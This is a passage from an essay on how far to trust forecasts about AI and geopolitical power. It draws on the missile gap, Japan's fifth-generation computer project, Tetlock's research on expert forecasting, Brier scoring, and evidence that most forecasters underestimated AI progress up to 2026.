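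Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further than most critics, concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). That is fair for the narrow claim about superintelligence, but Chinese state media also present AI as a contest. Liu and Widder found that Xinhua celebrated R1 as having put China in the lead. He and Heeks's literature review reports a broader criticism, that talk of an "AI cold war" exaggerates China's abilities and helps technology firms and defence contractors.

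A warning from someone who stands to gain is weak evidence if they would probably give it whether or not it was true. Suppose a lobbyist has a 95% chance of warning that China is ahead if it is, and a 90% chance if it isn't. The warning should multiply the odds that China is ahead by 95/90, or about 1.06, so it is almost no evidence. If an analyst has an 80% chance of giving the warning when it is true and a 20% chance when it is false, the odds should go up fourfold. The lobbyist's warning doesn't count against the claim, though. Nvidia had billions at stake when it predicted that chip controls would push China towards its own chips, and that prediction partly held up.

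### Missiles and thinking machines

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows how a feared rival can turn out to be much weaker than it looked. After Sputnik, American intelligence agencies estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and Nikita Khrushchev was boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In September 1961, after satellite photographs arrived, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, and the United States had several times as many. People had misread the 1958 figures, which described what Soviet industry could build if Moscow chose to, as what Moscow was building.

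The missile gap also shows that a claim can be right even when it serves the speaker's interests. In mid-1961 Air Force intelligence, whose service wanted more missiles, put the Soviet total at about 120. Army and Navy intelligence correctly thought there were only a few, though a low estimate suited their services just as well because they were competing with the Air Force for money.

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would use many processors at once to reason from stored facts and would hold conversations in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped found companies that sold similar AI software, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan could come to dominate computing. Partly in response, the Pentagon's research agency started a programme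 that spent about $1 billion over the next decade. Japan closed its project in 1992 after spending roughly $400 million. Its researchers had built working parallel machines, but none could hold a conversation, and ordinary computers had become so fast that few customers wanted special ones. The ministry offered the software free to anyone.

The missile gap didn't exist, but the Japanese project did, and Japan was ahead in memory chips. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrongly assumed that a determined government had picked the right technical method. Both cases are famous because they were false alarms, but American agencies have also underestimated rivals. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

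### How well do experts forecast?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades testing expert forecasts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events, and collected some 28,000 forecasts. On average, they did about as well as someone who gave every possible outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. About 15 per cent of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain didn't. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and famous experts did worse than obscure ones. The weaker record of famous experts matters a great deal for claims that spread through speeches and best-sellers.

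Experts' forecasts beat chance about a year ahead but lost most of that advantage by three to five years. Many claims about AI and power have deadlines further away than that.

Later forecasting tournaments were more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015 a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a contest with nearly 500 questions on world events. Tetlock's team recruited thousands of volunteers, trained them, and combined their answers. The team beat the official comparison group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. The best 2 per cent of volunteers, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days before an event than ordinary volunteers were at 100 days. But most questions closed within a year, so the contest gives little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2030.

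### Putting a price on confidence

These tournaments used the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the score is

B = (f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A 90 per cent forecast that fails costs 0.81, and a 60 per cent forecast that fails costs 0.36. If the event happens, they cost 0.01 and 0.16. Always answering 50 per cent costs 0.25 every time. (Tetlock's tournament used an older version that adds up both outcomes, which doubles all these numbers.)

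Suppose ten events each had a 60 per cent chance, and six happened. A forecaster who said 90 per cent every time was on the right side six times out of ten, but averages 0.33, worse than someone who shrugged and said 50. A forecaster who said 60 per cent averages 0.24. In general, if the true probability is p, the expected score is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first part depends on the forecast, and it is zero when f equals p. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe rather than a more confident one.

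Most of the claims about AI and power came without a probability, so nobody can score them this way. Eric Schmidt said in 2017 that China and the United States would "possibly" be level in five years. Such words can mean very different things even to the people who choose them. In 1951 the office of Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ran from 20 to 80 per cent. If the attack came, a forecast of 20 per cent would score 0.64 and one of 80 per cent would score 0.04, where lower is better, so the quality of the forecast would depend on which odds were meant.

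You can't judge even a probability forecast from one event, since things with a 10 per cent chance do happen. Judging a forecaster requires a long record of forecasts, and most officials and authors who made these claims have never kept one.

### When almost everyone was too cautious

Many bold claims about AI have failed, but discounting all of them would have been a mistake over the last year and a half. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI's technical progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18.

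| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast, higher than most) | 32 per cent | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 (Todd's own, higher than most) | 23 per cent | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
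| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

A 2022 tournament run by Tetlock's colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute had shown the same weakness. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google reached that standard in July 2025, so the forecasts' Brier scores were about 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

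Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he forecast a pace halfway between the old and new ones in case the faster one didn't last. He also misread benchmark scores. When ability grows exponentially, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20, so a forecaster who expects another 2-point rise will end up far too low.

Todd picked some of the examples and judged his own work, but the formal forecasts he used came from a panel that set its questions in advance, and the misses are too large to be explained by his choice of examples. Nearly all the misses are about what AI can do or how much it earns. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Superforecasters usually do well on politics by assuming that next year will look much like this one, and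 this also worked for the economy but not for mathematics.

Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted the mathematics, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", and anyone who had dismissed Schmidt because China didn't overtake the United States by 2025 would probably have agreed.
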